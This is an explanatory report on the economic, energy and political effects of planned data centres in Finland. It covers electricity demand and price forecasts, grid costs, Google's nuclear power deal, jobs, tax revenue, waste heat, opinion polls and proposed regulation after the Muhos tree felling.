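Finland used about 85 TWh of electricity in 2025. Data centres used about 2% of it, according to *Kantaverkon kehittaminen Suomessa ja Kymenlaaksossa*, a set of Fingrid slides (Sederlund, 2026). Total consumption grew by 5% in the first nine months of 2026, to 64.8 TWh, but Fingrid (2026) attributes this mainly to the cold start to the year.

Tripling the 2025 figure would take another 170 TWh a year, or about 19,400 MW running continuously. The table compares this with the existing data centres and the plans.

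| | Capacity | Yearly use at full load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing data centres in 2025 | 285 MW | 2.5 TWh |
| Industry association's forecast for 2030 | 1,500 MW | 13.1 TWh |
| VTT's upper estimate for 2030 | 3,368 MW | 29.5 TWh |
| All projects on Jukka Manner's June list | 7,777 MW | 68.1 TWh |
| Extra load needed to triple Finland's use | 19,400 MW | 170 TWh |
| Preliminary enquiries to Fingrid | 100,000 MW | 876 TWh |

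A tripling would therefore need two and a half times the capacity of all the projects on Manner's list, including those that are only feasibility studies. It looks possible only when compared with the 100,000 MW of enquiries, which is about six times Finland's peak consumption. Kuikka (2026) reported in *Datakeskuksiin hurjat 100 GW:n alustavat kyselyt, paljastaa Fingrid Vaasassa* that Mikko Heikkilä of Fingrid disclosed the enquiries at a panel in Vaasa in August.

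An enquiry commits a developer to even less than a building permit does. Fingrid calculated in 2025 that national electricity consumption would double only if developers fully built about 20% of the demand projects in its enquiries. By the same reasoning, consumption would triple only if they built about 40%.

The industry's own forecasts are much lower, but they are rising quickly. In February, BeBeez's *Finland's YIT plans data center in Kontiolahti* (2026) cited the Finnish Data Center Association's forecast of 1,500 MW in 2030. By October, the association's director was talking about 2,800 MW.

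In a study for the association, also from October, VTT expects data centres to use 13 to 23 TWh a year by the end of 2030. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) explains that this estimate assumes developers build every known project with a building permit. Data centres would then use 12–19% of Finland's electricity. VTT's figures imply that the centres would run at about three-quarters of full power on average. The permit assumption makes the range fairly high, unless new projects replace the ones that developers drop.

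Fingrid forecasts the whole country's consumption in two scenarios, which differ mainly in how well Finland competes for large electricity users. Fingrid's *Prospects for electricity production and consumption Q3 2026* (2026) gives these ranges:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | about 85 TWh | 106–123 TWh | 110–162 TWh |
| Generation | | 107–118 TWh | 128–171 TWh |

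Consumption would therefore grow by between 25% and 45% from 2025 to 2030. In the high scenario, consumption in 2030 is about 38% above the roughly 89 TWh that Finland is on course to use in 2026, which fits Fingrid's "almost 40%". Fingrid uses the high scenario to plan its grid, so it has a reason to include projects that may never be built, because a grid company that builds too little can't catch up quickly.

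Manner expects data centres alone to add between 20% and 50% to electricity consumption by the end of the decade. The lower end is roughly what the projects that already have an investment decision or a start date would use. The upper end would also require most of the projects still in planning to be running by then, which seems unlikely.

### How a data centre changes the price

The wholesale price comes from a daily auction. Producers offer electricity for each quarter-hour of the next day, and the power exchange accepts the cheapest offers first until there is enough to meet demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone.

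Wind farms offer their electricity very cheaply because they burn no fuel. Nuclear plants are also cheap to run once built. When wind, nuclear and hydropower can't meet demand, the exchange has to accept more expensive offers, such as those from plants that burn fuel. A data centre that runs constantly adds the same demand to every auction, but its effect on the price varies. The next offer may cost almost the same as the last one accepted on a windy night, but several times as much on a calm, freezing evening.

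Samuli Honkapuro, professor of energy markets at LUT University, said in Demokraatti's *Professori* (2026) that Google's new centres would make a price spike worse if they ran at full power during it. He also said that the system has room for them during the many hours when the wind is strong and the price is close to zero.

In an invented example, new data centres raise the price of electricity by 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in the 300 hours of the year when supply is tightest, and by 0.2 cents in all the others. The average price over the year then rises by about half a cent. Nearly two-thirds of that rise comes from the 300 hours, which are less than 4% of the year. The yearly average can therefore hide most of the problem, which is concentrated in a few hours.

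Households with a spot-price contract would pay more at once, while those with a fixed price would pay more when they renew. Bills would rise most for people who heat their homes with electricity, because they use the most in the coldest weeks.

### Cold weeks without wind

Finland had such a period from 19 January to 15 February 2026. Fingrid's *Sähköjärjestelmän toiminta talvella 2025–2026* (2026) reports that the weather was exceptionally cold with very little wind, and that ice on the turbines at times cut wind power to practically nothing. The highest electricity price of the winter was 65.5 cents per kilowatt-hour before tax, compared with a winter average of 9.5 cents.

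High consumption alone didn't cause the spikes. Finland set its all-time consumption record, 15,553 MW, on the evening of 8 January, when it was 19 degrees below zero. But wind farms were producing 5,768 MW at the time, and the price was only 9.2 cents.

If demand matched the record on a very cold, calm day, Finland would have roughly 200 MW of spare capacity with its electric boilers switched off, before counting exports to Estonia. Fingrid estimated before the winter that domestic power stations could supply about 11,700 MW on such a day. The links from Sweden can carry about 3,100 MW more, for a total of 14,800 MW. Record demand was about 14,600 MW, excluding 933 MW for electric boilers, which can stop when the price is high.

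In February, the industry association forecast that data centres would grow from 285 to 1,500 MW, an increase six times as large as that margin. If the data centres ran at full power, Finland would have to import from Estonia, which normally buys from Finland in winter, or other users would have to cut back. Some users already do, and Fingrid saw demand fall by several hundred megawatts in expensive hours.

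Building more wind farms would add little electricity in these weeks. Fingrid assumes that turbines produce 6% of their capacity on a calm winter day, so covering another 1,215 MW would take about 20,000 MW of new turbines, more than twice the roughly 9,400 MW Finland has. Manner says the existing links to Sweden are fully used and that a new one takes six or seven years. More links would help, but only when Sweden has electricity to spare.

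The margin was thin even with today's few data centres. On the morning of 2 February, wind power fell much faster than forecast, and Fingrid had to buy extra electricity at short notice. It used 509 of the 529 MW on offer, at a price of up to 4.40 euros per kilowatt-hour. That winter, Finland also had no strategic reserve, which is a set of power stations that the state pays to stand by for emergencies.

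### How much could bills rise?

The most concrete estimate is for Estonia, which shares much of Finland's electricity market. The Latvian report *Plaši datu centri Somijā var sadārdzināt elektrību Igaunijā* (BNN, 2026) cites experts who warned that Google's centres in Finland could add half a cent per kilowatt-hour to Estonian prices. The effect in Finland would probably be at least as large, because the extra demand is on the Finnish side and the cables between the countries are sometimes full.

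An increase of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would add about 10 euros to the annual bill for a flat that uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and about 90 euros for an electrically heated house that uses 18,000. If, as is typical in Finland, electricity itself makes up roughly half of the bill and distribution and tax make up the rest, the increase would add about 4%.

A 40% higher bill would need the market price to rise by about 80%, or 5 cents, which is ten times the half cent estimated for Google's centres. Many other companies are also planning sites, and each extra megawatt costs more in a tight market, so the total effect could be several times half a cent if generation doesn't keep up. But if prices stayed that high for years, companies would build new power stations and some developers would go elsewhere. A 40% rise in one bad winter month is much more plausible than a lasting one.

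Jussi Jyrinsalo, who heads grid planning at Fingrid, has said that prices may rise if developers build a large share of the planned centres, according to InternetUA. Antti Paananen of the Energy Authority, the state regulator, said in the same report that it is hard to link the market price to any single large user. Dozens of data centres could still affect the price together, even if the effect of each one is hard to identify.

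A freeze on construction in Finland wouldn't remove the risk entirely. Sederlund points out that data centres built in Sweden or Norway would also affect Finnish prices, while Finland would miss the benefits of the investment. This argument is fair for ordinary weeks but weaker for the most expensive hours, because once the transmission links from Sweden are full, extra demand there no longer raises the Finnish price in the same way.

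### Who pays for the grid?

Bills could also rise through grid fees. Fingrid charges local network companies and large users for the transmission grid, and the local companies pass the cost on to households. Fingrid expects to invest about 2 billion euros in the grid from 2026 to 2029.

Fingrid raised its fees by 8% at the start of 2026, partly to pay for investments to meet customers' future needs. The increase also covers the cost of running a larger system and protecting the grid in a worse security situation, so data centres account for only part of it.

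The amounts are small for a household. If Fingrid borrowed the 2 billion euros for 40 years at 5% interest, the repayments would be about 117 million euros a year. That is about 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour at Finland's present consumption, or 25 euros a year for the electrically heated house. Data centres would pay part of this, and Fingrid would need some of the new lines even without them.

A large, steady customer can lower the fees for everyone else if the grid already has room for it, because it pays part of the fixed costs. But if Fingrid builds lines for data centres that never open, the other customers pay for them. Fingrid's building-permit rule reduces this risk only a little, because many developers with permits have no customers for their data centres.

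The effect on bills also depends on where the data centres are built. Electricity lost as heat in the transmission grid cost Fingrid's customers about 84 million euros in 2025, according to Fingrid's *Miksi uutta sähkön kulutusta kannattaa sijoittaa* (2026). Building a data centre close to power stations reduces these losses and the need for new lines. This favours sites in the north and west, near the wind farms, although building there can require clearing more forest than reusing an old paper mill in the south.

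Fingrid has also proposed basing its fees more on how much power a customer draws and less on the total energy it uses, and possibly varying the charge for losses by region. These changes could bring what large users pay closer to the costs they cause. Fingrid (2025) has introduced a conditional connection agreement for large consumption projects. Such agreements usually let the grid company limit a customer's power when the grid is congested, which reduces the need for new lines but does not necessarily help when electricity is scarce.

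### Google's deal for Loviisa's electricity

Google has agreed to buy up to half the output of Fortum's Loviisa nuclear plant for 22 years. Fortum is a mostly state-owned energy company. Loviisa's two reactors produce about 8 TWh a year, so Google could buy up to about 4 TWh a year, nearly 5% of the electricity Finland now uses annually.

It is unclear how much of this the new centres need, because Google gave no precise forecast of their consumption when it announced them. *Googlen datakeskukset kuluttavat yllättävän vähän sähköä, kertoo Kalevan teettämä laskelma* (Kallio, 2026) reported a calculation, commissioned by Kaleva, that they might use only half as much as the steelworks at Tornio, one of the country's largest electricity users. The regional conservation association's estimate for Muhos alone, 1,000 to 1,300 MW, is far higher. The lower figure may cover only the first buildings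 and the higher one all nine. Google's purchase of up to 4 TWh a year suggests that it is preparing to use more electricity than Kaleva's calculation indicates.

Supporters of the deal say it helps keep existing supply. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reports that the contract will help the Loviisa nuclear plant run until 2050 instead of closing in 2030. If Fortum would otherwise have closed the plant, the deal saves about 8 TWh a year and Google takes at most half, so other electricity users would be better off. They would benefit most in calm winter weeks, because nuclear power doesn't depend on the wind.

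Loviisa would probably have stayed open after 2030 even without the deal. Fortum wanted to keep running it, and in February 2023, more than three years before the deal, the government granted its application for a licence until 2050. But low electricity prices in windy hours cut nuclear plants' profits, and having a buyer for 22 years makes it safer for Fortum to pay for repairs and upgrades. The contract therefore probably makes it more likely that Loviisa will still be running in the 2040s.

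Google's contract with Fortum doesn't by itself change the total supply of electricity or the demand for it. Loviisa's electricity will flow into the same grid as before. Fortum sells it at market prices, and households never had a right to buy it at cost, so the claim that Google is taking cheap electricity from other Finns is partly a misunderstanding.

Google's new data centres do add as much as 4 TWh of consumption, though. If Loviisa would have kept running anyway, no new generation comes with them, and other users have to bid for the electricity that remains. The contract could also make fixed-price deals more expensive for other companies, because Fortum has less electricity left to promise years ahead. The critics are therefore right that buying old nuclear power doesn't make up for new consumption, even though the contract itself takes nothing from households.

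### Would new power stations and flexible use solve the problem?

Teknologiateollisuus, the trade association for Finnish technology companies, argues in *Datakeskuksista kestävän kasvun ja TKI-toiminnan alusta* (2025) that data centres speed up investment in renewable energy and the grid. This is plausible, because the price of electricity falls towards zero when many wind turbines run at once, and data centres that buy electricity in those hours make new wind farms more profitable.

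Google's plan partly supports the argument. It includes 629 MW of new wind power and a 94 MW battery, according to *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* (Stanciuc, 2026). The turbines would produce about 1.3 TWh a year if they ran at 24% of capacity, the average in Manner's data for 2026. On a calm winter day they might supply 38 MW. A battery can help for a few hours but cannot store enough for a windless week.

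Fingrid's forecast also suggests that annual generation can grow almost as fast as consumption. If the higher figures for 2030 belong to the same scenario, Finland would produce about 5 TWh less than it used that year and import the difference. By 2035, it would produce more than it used in both scenarios. But most of the new electricity would come from wind and solar power, so Finland could still have a shortage in January even with a surplus over the year.

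Flexible use would help more in those weeks. Honkapuro believes that Finland has enough fossil-free generation for the extra demand, and that the main question is whether data centres can cut their use when electricity is scarce. A company can pause training an AI model and continue later, or move some of its computing to centres in other countries, but it is harder to delay answers to users who are waiting for them.

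So far the companies have shown little interest in adjusting their electricity use. Google's Antti Järvinen said at the September announcement that the company's centres would not do so much during price spikes. According to Manner's slides, another large operator answered "We don't have the incentive to do that" when asked in May whether it could reduce its consumption if the grid was under strain.

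A data centre owner with paying customers would rather buy electricity at last winter's highest price, 655 euros per megawatt-hour, than switch the computers off, because the computers cost so much. Sesterce's planned centre at Jämsä has a budget of 50 million euros per megawatt. If about 39 million of that is for chips and other equipment that lasts five years, each hour of use has to earn about 890 euros per megawatt just to pay for the equipment.

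High prices alone are therefore unlikely to make new AI data centres flexible. Teknologiateollisuus recommends encouraging them to help balance the electricity system, but a binding condition in the grid connection would be more reliable. If power were cut in the 100 hours of the year when supply is tightest, an operator would lose only about 1% of its computing time. That seems a small loss for a centre that mostly trains models, and it would avoid much of the harm to other users.

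## What do the towns and the state gain, and do Finns think it enough?

Data centres bring Finland a lot of building work and some useful tax income, but few permanent jobs for the money invested. A small town can gain far more per resident than the country as a whole. Most Finns seem willing to accept data centres on conditions that the existing sites only partly meet.

### The case for data centres

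Supporters point out that Finnish builders are short of work, and that many small municipalities are short of money and have lost the mills that used to support them. They argue that a data centre brings in foreign money, pays property tax for decades and needs few municipal services. They add that it can heat homes and keep data and computing power in Finland.

*Datakeskustoimialan potentiaali Suomessa* (2025) gives the fullest version of this case. It summarises a study that the Finnish Data Center Association (FDCA) and the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) commissioned from the consultancy Ramboll. Counting only projects with an investment decision, Ramboll estimated that construction would create 44,000 person-years of work (one person working full-time for a year) by 2030. The finished centres would then support 9,900 jobs, including those at suppliers and in local services.

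Pervilä and Kangasharju (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Helsinki, object in *Datakeskusten faktat ja fiktiot* that such models are only as accurate as the capacity figures put into them. They point out that developers apply for the highest power they might ever need and then add servers gradually. Google's site at Hamina took more than 13 years to reach about 80 MW. The warning is fair, although a site that opened in 2011 may be a poor guide to how fast companies will fill AI data centres now.

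### Building work

Kimmo Palonen, who chairs the construction workers' union, wrote in Rakentaja-lehti's *Datakeskukset, uhka vai mahdollisuus?* (2026) that without data centres the industry would stay in a wretched state for a long time, because housing construction has not recovered. The jobs are more valuable now than they would be in a boom, because sites can add to total employment by hiring unemployed builders instead of mostly taking builders from other projects.

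About 10,000 people were working on Finnish data centre projects in the summer of 2026, and 50–70% of them (5,000 to 7,000) came from Finland, according to the estimate that Pervilä and Kangasharju find most credible. Demokraatti reports that VTT expects 34,000 to 66,000 person-years of work from 2027 to 2030. That equals 8,500 to 16,500 people working throughout those four years. It amounts to about two person-years per million euros of construction spending.

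Google's own figure is much higher. Koley writes that the company's 13 billion euro plan will support over 37,000 jobs across Finland in 2027 and 2028. If each of those jobs lasted both years, they would amount to over 74,000 person-years of work, more than VTT's upper estimate for the whole industry over four years. Google may be counting person-years rather than jobs, or including many jobs only loosely connected to its sites.

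### Permanent jobs and the Hamina record

Hamina, a town of about 19,000 people, has the longest record with data centres. According to Google, more than 2,000 people from 50 companies helped build the first phase of its data centre there, which was completed in September 2011. Associated Press' *Google to expand its Finnish data center* (2012) put the permanent staff at 90 in summer 2012. By late 2024, about 400 people worked at the site full-time, Good News Finland reported.

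The table compares Hamina with other sites and forecasts. The Vaasa figures come from press reports of a plan there, and Google's projection of 7,000 jobs comes from ITPro's *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub*.

| | Investment | Permanent jobs | Jobs per million euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamina, first phase | €200 million | 90 | 0.45 |
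| Hamina, expansion announced in 2012 | €150 million | 25 | 0.17 |
| Hamina, total by 2024 | €3.5 billion | about 400 | 0.11 |
| Vaasa plan | up to €8 billion | about 150 | 0.02 |
| VTT's forecast for Finland in 2030 | €16.5–32 billion | 3,500–6,000 | about 0.2 |
| Google's projection for its 13 billion euro plan | €13 billion | 7,000 | 0.54 |

The ratios are not strictly comparable. VTT leaves out servers, which makes its ratio look better, while the Vaasa total probably includes them. Google's projection includes jobs in other businesses. At Hamina's overall ratio, 13 billion euros would create about 1,500 jobs at the sites, so most of the 7,000 would have to be elsewhere.

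Hamina's own figures suggest that each expansion adds fewer jobs for the money than the one before. This makes sense, because a site with twice as many servers doesn't need twice as many guards or managers.

The Hamina data centre has more workers than the usual estimates would suggest, with about 400 people for some 80 MW. Pervilä and Kangasharju cite estimates of 64 to 150 staff for a 100 MW centre and think a modern one may need fewer. Contractors probably account for part of the difference, since FDCA and EK estimate that a data centre has as many outside workers as employees. The site has also been expanding for most of its life, which takes more workers than routine operation.

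The 400 jobs are a real gain for Hamina. They are a weak argument for approving every new centre, though, because a more automated site may not provide as many.

### What a town earns in property tax

Google pays Hamina about 1.5 million euros a year in property tax, or roughly 80 euros per resident. Finnish municipalities collect an average of about 2,500 euros of tax per resident, so if Hamina is typical, Google's property tax makes up about 3% of the town's tax income. The sum is small compared with the 3.5 billion euros of investment, partly because the tax applies to land and buildings, not servers.

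The same tax would matter much more in a smaller place. At Hamina's rate per megawatt, a 300 MW centre would pay about 5.6 million euros a year. In Muhos, which has about 9,000 residents, that would be more than 600 euros per resident, or about a quarter of an average municipality's tax income per resident. New buildings might bring in more tax than Hamina's converted mill.

Muhos's land-use agreement with Tuike is worth even more at first. It totals 26 million euros, or about 2,900 euros per resident, which is more than the average municipality collects in tax per resident in a year. But such agreements normally help pay for roads, pipes and other works for a new site, so Muhos can't treat all of the money as profit.

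Google has also promised 31 million euros over four years to Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. An equal split would give each about 1.9 million euros a year, which is more than Hamina gets in property tax. The practical measures promised in Google's *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* include solar panels on municipal flats and heat pumps in schools. Unlike a tax, these payments are voluntary and depend on what Google agrees to fund.

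### What the state earns

Google's subsidiary Tuike paid about 8.9 million euros in corporate tax in 2022. At Finland's 20% rate, that implies a taxable profit of about 45 million euros. Google earns far more from its services worldwide, but a subsidiary that runs servers for its parent typically earns only a modest margin on its costs.

FDCA and EK give a higher figure for Tuike, an average of about 20 million euros a year from 2018 to 2023. Their figure includes tax on wages, which probably explains most of the difference.

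Value-added tax (VAT) is the most disputed part of the calculation. Ramboll estimated that a working 100 MW centre generates 14.4 million euros of VAT a year and 13.4 million euros of all other taxes combined. But operators can reclaim the VAT on their purchases, and many sell no services in Finland that would require them to charge it. Pervilä and Kangasharju cite a refund of 240 million euros to one operator in one year. They infer that it went to either Google or Nebius, a cloud company with a large centre at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki.

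They calculate that the refund of 240 million euros would cover 15 years of corporate and property tax at 11 million euros a year, the most that any single data centre is known to have paid. At that rate it would cover nearly 22 years. The comparison makes the refund look worse than it is, however, because the refund returns VAT on about 1 billion euros of purchases, and a paper mill that exports its paper gets the same treatment. The state neither loses nor gains the 240 million euros. Much of the VAT in Ramboll's estimate therefore shouldn't count as a benefit, though the part that workers pay when they spend their wages in Finland should.

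The electricity tax is now a more dependable source of income, because it doesn't depend on where a company reports its profits. According to Pervilä and Kangasharju, the end of the lower rate costs an 80 MW centre about 15 million euros a year, which alone is more than the 11 million euros. If data centres use 13 to 23 TWh in 2030, as VTT expects, the general rate of 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about 290 to 515 million euros a year.

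### Waste heat

The water that cools a data centre's computers is only lukewarm when it leaves them. A district heating network needs hotter water, so the heating company has to install heat pumps and pay for the electricity to run them. At Hamina the heat pump plant cost about 5 million euros, or 2,500 euros per customer.

Google gives the heat to the local company, Haminan Energia, for free. Google expected it to cover 80% of the network's annual demand. Somvanshi's headline, *Google's Data Center Heat Recovery to Warm 80% of Finnish Homes*, wrongly applies that figure to the whole country. Pervilä and Kangasharju estimate that the heat is enough for about 2,000 customers. If each uses 15 MWh a year, together they need 30 GWh. A centre that draws 80 MW gives off about 700 GWh a year, so more than 95% of its heat would still go to waste.

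Building more heat pumps would not change this, because both Hamina and Mäntsälä say they already get all the waste heat they need. Customers' bills are not falling in either town, even though the heat is free. This is a reason to doubt the promise in Google's *Muhos, Finland* that the community will benefit from lower energy costs. The town may still burn less fuel and be better protected when fuel prices rise.

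Large cities can use much more of the heat. Microsoft and Fortum plan to supply about 40% of the district heating demand around Microsoft's sites west of Helsinki, starting in about 2028. Google's new sites are in places with far fewer homes to heat. Kajaani has other ideas for using the heat, such as greenhouses, fish farms, heated pavements and outdoor pools that stay open all winter. Project manager Sirpa Keränen told Nordic Labour Journal that these were high-level dreams, but technically achievable.

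### How much of the money stays in Finland?

Most of the money for an AI data centre goes on chips and other equipment, which operators usually buy from foreign manufacturers through their parent companies. At Sesterce's planned centre in Jämsä, equipment probably accounts for more than three-quarters of the budget.

Google says its plan will add 3.6 billion euros a year to Finland's GDP in 2027 and 2028. That would total 7.2 billion euros, or 55% of the 13 billion Google plans to invest. This is hard to reconcile with Jämsä's split unless relatively little of the investment goes to computing equipment or knock-on effects make up much of the estimate.

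Most of the profits leave too. In Aalto University's *Europe hosts the servers, others reap the rewards?*, the doctoral researcher Kaarlo Liukkonen says that they flow out of the EU to technology giants. Operators from outside Europe account for well over two-thirds of the electricity used by data centres in the EU.

Some Finnish companies gain from the data centres. Google says it had more than 600 Finnish suppliers at Hamina from 2023 to 2025, and Taloustaito's *Nämä Helsingin pörssin yhtiöt hyötyvät datakeskusbuumista* (2026) describes strong demand for Fortum's shares after the company signed an electricity contract with Google. But foreign investors also own part of these companies.

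All the large estimates of national benefit come from Google or from studies the industry commissioned. Pervilä and Kangasharju are more independent, but they check individual claims and do not estimate a total. None of these sources subtracts the costs to other electricity users and the harm to nature from the gains, so even an accurate jobs figure would not show whether Finland benefits overall.

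The hope that data centres will provide a base for Finnish computing is the hardest to test. FDCA and EK argue that processing data in Finland improves security of supply and keeps the data under Finnish and EU rules. Having the data in Finland helps with some risks, such as a cut undersea cable. It gives less protection against foreign governments when the operator is American, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

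Data centres don't automatically bring research and product development either. In *Datakeskukset ovat Suomen epätoivoinvestointeja* (Kautio, 2026), the MEP Aura Salla argues that data warehouses do not bring high-technology jobs to Finland. Pervilä and Kangasharju add that companies increasingly build to standard modular designs, which leaves little room for local innovation. Finland can host advanced computing, as some of Europe's supercomputers are in Kajaani, but researchers can use those whether or not Google builds a data centre nearby.

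### What the polls show

Supporters can most easily cite the figure from Helen's *Finns accept data centres when they deliver tangible benefits* (2026). Helen, Helsinki's energy company, paid for the survey and has an interest in data centres' waste heat because it sells district heating. Norstat questioned 1,010 people aged 18 to 75 in an online panel in September 2025, a year before they could have read about the felling at Muhos. Helen published the results in May 2026.

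In its more detailed account, Helen reports that 75% have a positive view of using data centres' waste heat. Helen also says that 75% accept data centres if district heating uses that heat, but this is a different claim, because someone can dislike data centres and still prefer that their heat warms homes. Only "more than a quarter" would accept data centres specifically on condition that district heating uses the heat.

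The local result is less favourable, with 49% saying they would accept a data centre in their area if it brought the region economic benefits. Support would probably be lower if the question did not assume those benefits, which are in dispute.

In a June 2026 poll by Maaseudun Tulevaisuus, a majority wanted the law to limit the building of data centres (Tuominen, 2026, *MT-kysely*). Left Alliance supporters were the most in favour of limits, while people in the countryside viewed data centres more favourably than others did. This rural support fits the backing for Google's project in Vaala and suggests that the marchers in the cities did not speak for rural Finland as a whole.

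On 15 September, Suomenmaa's *Kysely* (2026) reported that over 70% of Finns viewed data centre projects favourably if the country secured its electricity production. This is consistent with the June poll, because a person can welcome data centres in general, want a law that limits them and expect the government to secure the electricity first.

People answered all three polls before the allegation of illegal felling at Muhos became public on 17 September, so the polls can't show how it changed opinion. *Homes first, data centres last* (Palstra, 2026) presents a later YouGov poll for the campaign group People vs Big Tech, which covered seven European countries but not Finland. Between 74% and 88% of those who ranked homes, local industry and data centres for grid connections put data centres last. Few people would put a data centre ahead of a home, so this measures priorities more than opposition.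 Comparing it with Helen's 75% wouldn't help much in judging the effect of the felling. Repeating one of the Finnish questions would be the best test.

Support for data centres may depend on how the question is worded. In a Norwegian survey that did not promise heat or local income in return, only 25% thought it right for Norway to invest in data centres, and 16% expected them to create real local value, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *8 av 10 vil lagre norske data i Norge*. Schneider Electric, which paid for the survey, sells equipment to data centres and would not have wanted such low support. But Norwegians may also be more sceptical than Finns, and unlike in Finland, opposition was stronger in rural areas than in the large cities.

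*Kuusi kysymystä datakeskuksista, joihin kansanedustajaehdokas voi joutua vastaamaan* (Saksi, 2026) reports on interviews with 40 municipal leaders, which Jukka Saksi conducted in autumn 2026 without outside funding. About a quarter of the leaders wanted national guidance, though some warned that sudden regulation could damage trust. About a quarter also described pressure aimed at individuals. More than half said that whether a project goes ahead at all depends on the electricity grid, so a municipality can be criticised for a data centre and never receive the tax.

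## How have the government, parties, towns and companies responded?

No minister or company appears to have replied directly to the marches of 7 November, although some may have done so in local or social media. Most statements and proposals predate the marches and concern Google's investment or the felling at Muhos. The opposition parties have proposed stricter rules, but not the freeze the marchers demanded. The government's bills would tighten control of data centres in some ways and loosen it in others.

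### The government before the marches

The Break—Down reports that Prime Minister Petteri Orpo has called attracting investment a top priority and argues that "the value of the data economy extends far beyond direct investment". Sakari Bister, the campaign organiser, answered that most Finns want investment too, but not regardless of the consequences.

Veli-Matti Mattila, who wrote the data centre roadmap for Orpo's government, advised it to continue the electricity tax relief and simplify permits for centres with high added value, according to Baltic News' *Finland sets out measures to attract data centres with high value added*. Finance Minister Riikka Purra dropped the planned relief on 1 September. The decision came before Google's announcement, the citizens' initiative and the news from Muhos, so it wasn't a concession to the protesters.

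The government was also drafting a permit requirement for foreign investors before the protests began. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment sent the draft out for comment in the summer of 2026. Uusitalo reports that the requirement would cover some investments that create new businesses, including data centres. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which prepares Finland for crises, would decide on permits in the first stage and the ministry in the second. An investor who went ahead without a permit might have to pay a penalty.

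The current law treats investors from the EU and the EFTA countries, such as Norway and Iceland, differently from others. The draft would end that distinction, so the French company Sesterce, like Google, might need a permit. Business and technology associations objected that this definition of a foreign investor was too broad and could drive investors away. For a data centre worth billions, one more permit would probably matter only if the decision was slow or hard to predict, because the developer already has to wait for zoning and a grid connection.

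The Finnish Security and Intelligence Service (Supo) supports the law. In June it told the news agency STT that permits would particularly help with the risks of data centres, and that authoritarian states such as China and Russia have many reasons to want to own data centres in Finland. An owner can decide who enters the building and who maintains the machines. But many owners rent their centres out, so a check on the owner would not necessarily show whose computers are inside.

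In October the tree felling at Muhos raised the question of penalties. Sari Multala, the minister for climate and the environment, is also in charge of energy. When the Licensing and Supervision Agency called on Google to stop work, she told Finnish media that every company in Finland must follow Finnish law. She added that an international company is ultimately responsible for its subcontractors, according to Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026). Three days later, Kaleva's *Uutissuomalainen* (2026) reported Multala's view that the present law on environmental impact assessment doesn't allow direct sanctions for such failures.

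Multala pointed to a bill already before Parliament that would tighten the rules for companies that neglect environmental permits. The bill may not prevent tree felling like that at Muhos. Google argued that it needed only a forest-use notice to fell the trees, and a penalty for missing permits has no effect where the law requires none. The bill could matter more for the ditching, because the agency says the project needed a permit under the Water Act.

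### What the opposition parties proposed

The Left Alliance reacted first, on 10 September, the day after Google's announcement. Demokraatti's *Vasemmistoliitosta varoitus* (2026) reports that its MPs wanted national steering of the industry and an approval procedure for new data centres. The group's vice-chair, Timo Furuholm, said that Orpo put a bewildering amount of trust in the technology giants' assurances about electricity, and that neither the electricity nor the grid would be sufficient without regulation. His warning is fair for cold weeks without wind, when Finland has almost no spare capacity, but less convincing for the year as a whole, since Fingrid expects generation to grow almost as fast as consumption.

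Eight days later, on 18 September, the citizens' initiative reached the 50,000 signatures it needed to go to Parliament. Virtanen (2026), in *Kansalaisaloite datakeskusten sähkönkäytön rajoittamisesta etenee eduskuntaan*, reports that it collected them within days. If this is the initiative by Rein in the Data Centres, as the dates suggest, it took about three days, and the signature deadline of March 2027 no longer matters. According to Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan* (2026), the initiative asks for conditions on data centres' grid connections and a new environmental fee. These proposals are more specific than most of the marchers' demands, and Parliament could write both into law without stopping any project.

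The same day, the Social Democratic MP Ville Skinnari submitted a bill that would require an EIA for every data centre of at least 50 MW. Skinnari, a former minister for foreign trade, welcomes data centres that bring work and expertise to Finland. Demokraatti's *Ville Skinnarilta aloite* (2026) quotes his argument that one centre can use as much electricity as a large city, so Finns need to know its effects before anyone builds it. The comparison is accurate for the largest project on Jukka Manner's list, which would use somewhat more electricity than Helsinki does, but a 50 MW centre would use less than a tenth as much.

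The bill would mainly affect medium-sized centres. At present a large centre can need an EIA because of its backup generators, but only if they can produce roughly 120 MW. A centre of 50 to 120 MW may therefore avoid an assessment unless the agency requires one. Skinnari gave the example of Kiveriö in Lahti, his home region, where neighbours are very worried about a planned data centre. But the bill would have changed nothing at Muhos or Otanmäki, where Google already had to do an EIA and cleared the forest before finishing the assessment.

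Multala's remark about sanctions drew demands on 9 October for a change in the law. The Social Democrat Eveliina Heinäluoma said in Demokraatti's *Googlen selviäminen hakkuista sanktioitta herätti opposition* (2026) that it wasn't enough for a minister to note that there are no sanctions. She asked whether the bill on environmental permits would also cover EIA obligations. She also argued that companies which wait for their assessments should not lose out to companies that don't. A developer that starts six months early may win a customer from a competitor that waits.

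Centre Party leader Antti Kaikkonen made the most precise proposal about penalties. He wants an administrative fine for serious breaches of the EIA law, which an authority could impose without a criminal trial. The amount would depend on the seriousness of the breach and the company's worldwide turnover. He says that Norway and Iceland already have similar administrative penalties, and that in Denmark a developer who starts without permission can get a criminal fine.

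Linking the fine to turnover would make a large difference for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had a turnover of about 350 billion dollars in 2024, so a fine of 0.1% would be about 310 million euros, or 2.4% of the Finnish investment plan. That might make it cheaper to wait for an assessment. But it would not punish Google for the trees it felled in 2026, because a new penalty can apply only to later breaches.

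The government could hardly object to such fines in principle, since its own draft law on foreign investment includes a penalty for going ahead without a permit. If the draft passed and the current law on environmental impact assessments (EIAs) stayed the same, a company could be fined for skipping a check on its ownership but not for skipping an EIA.

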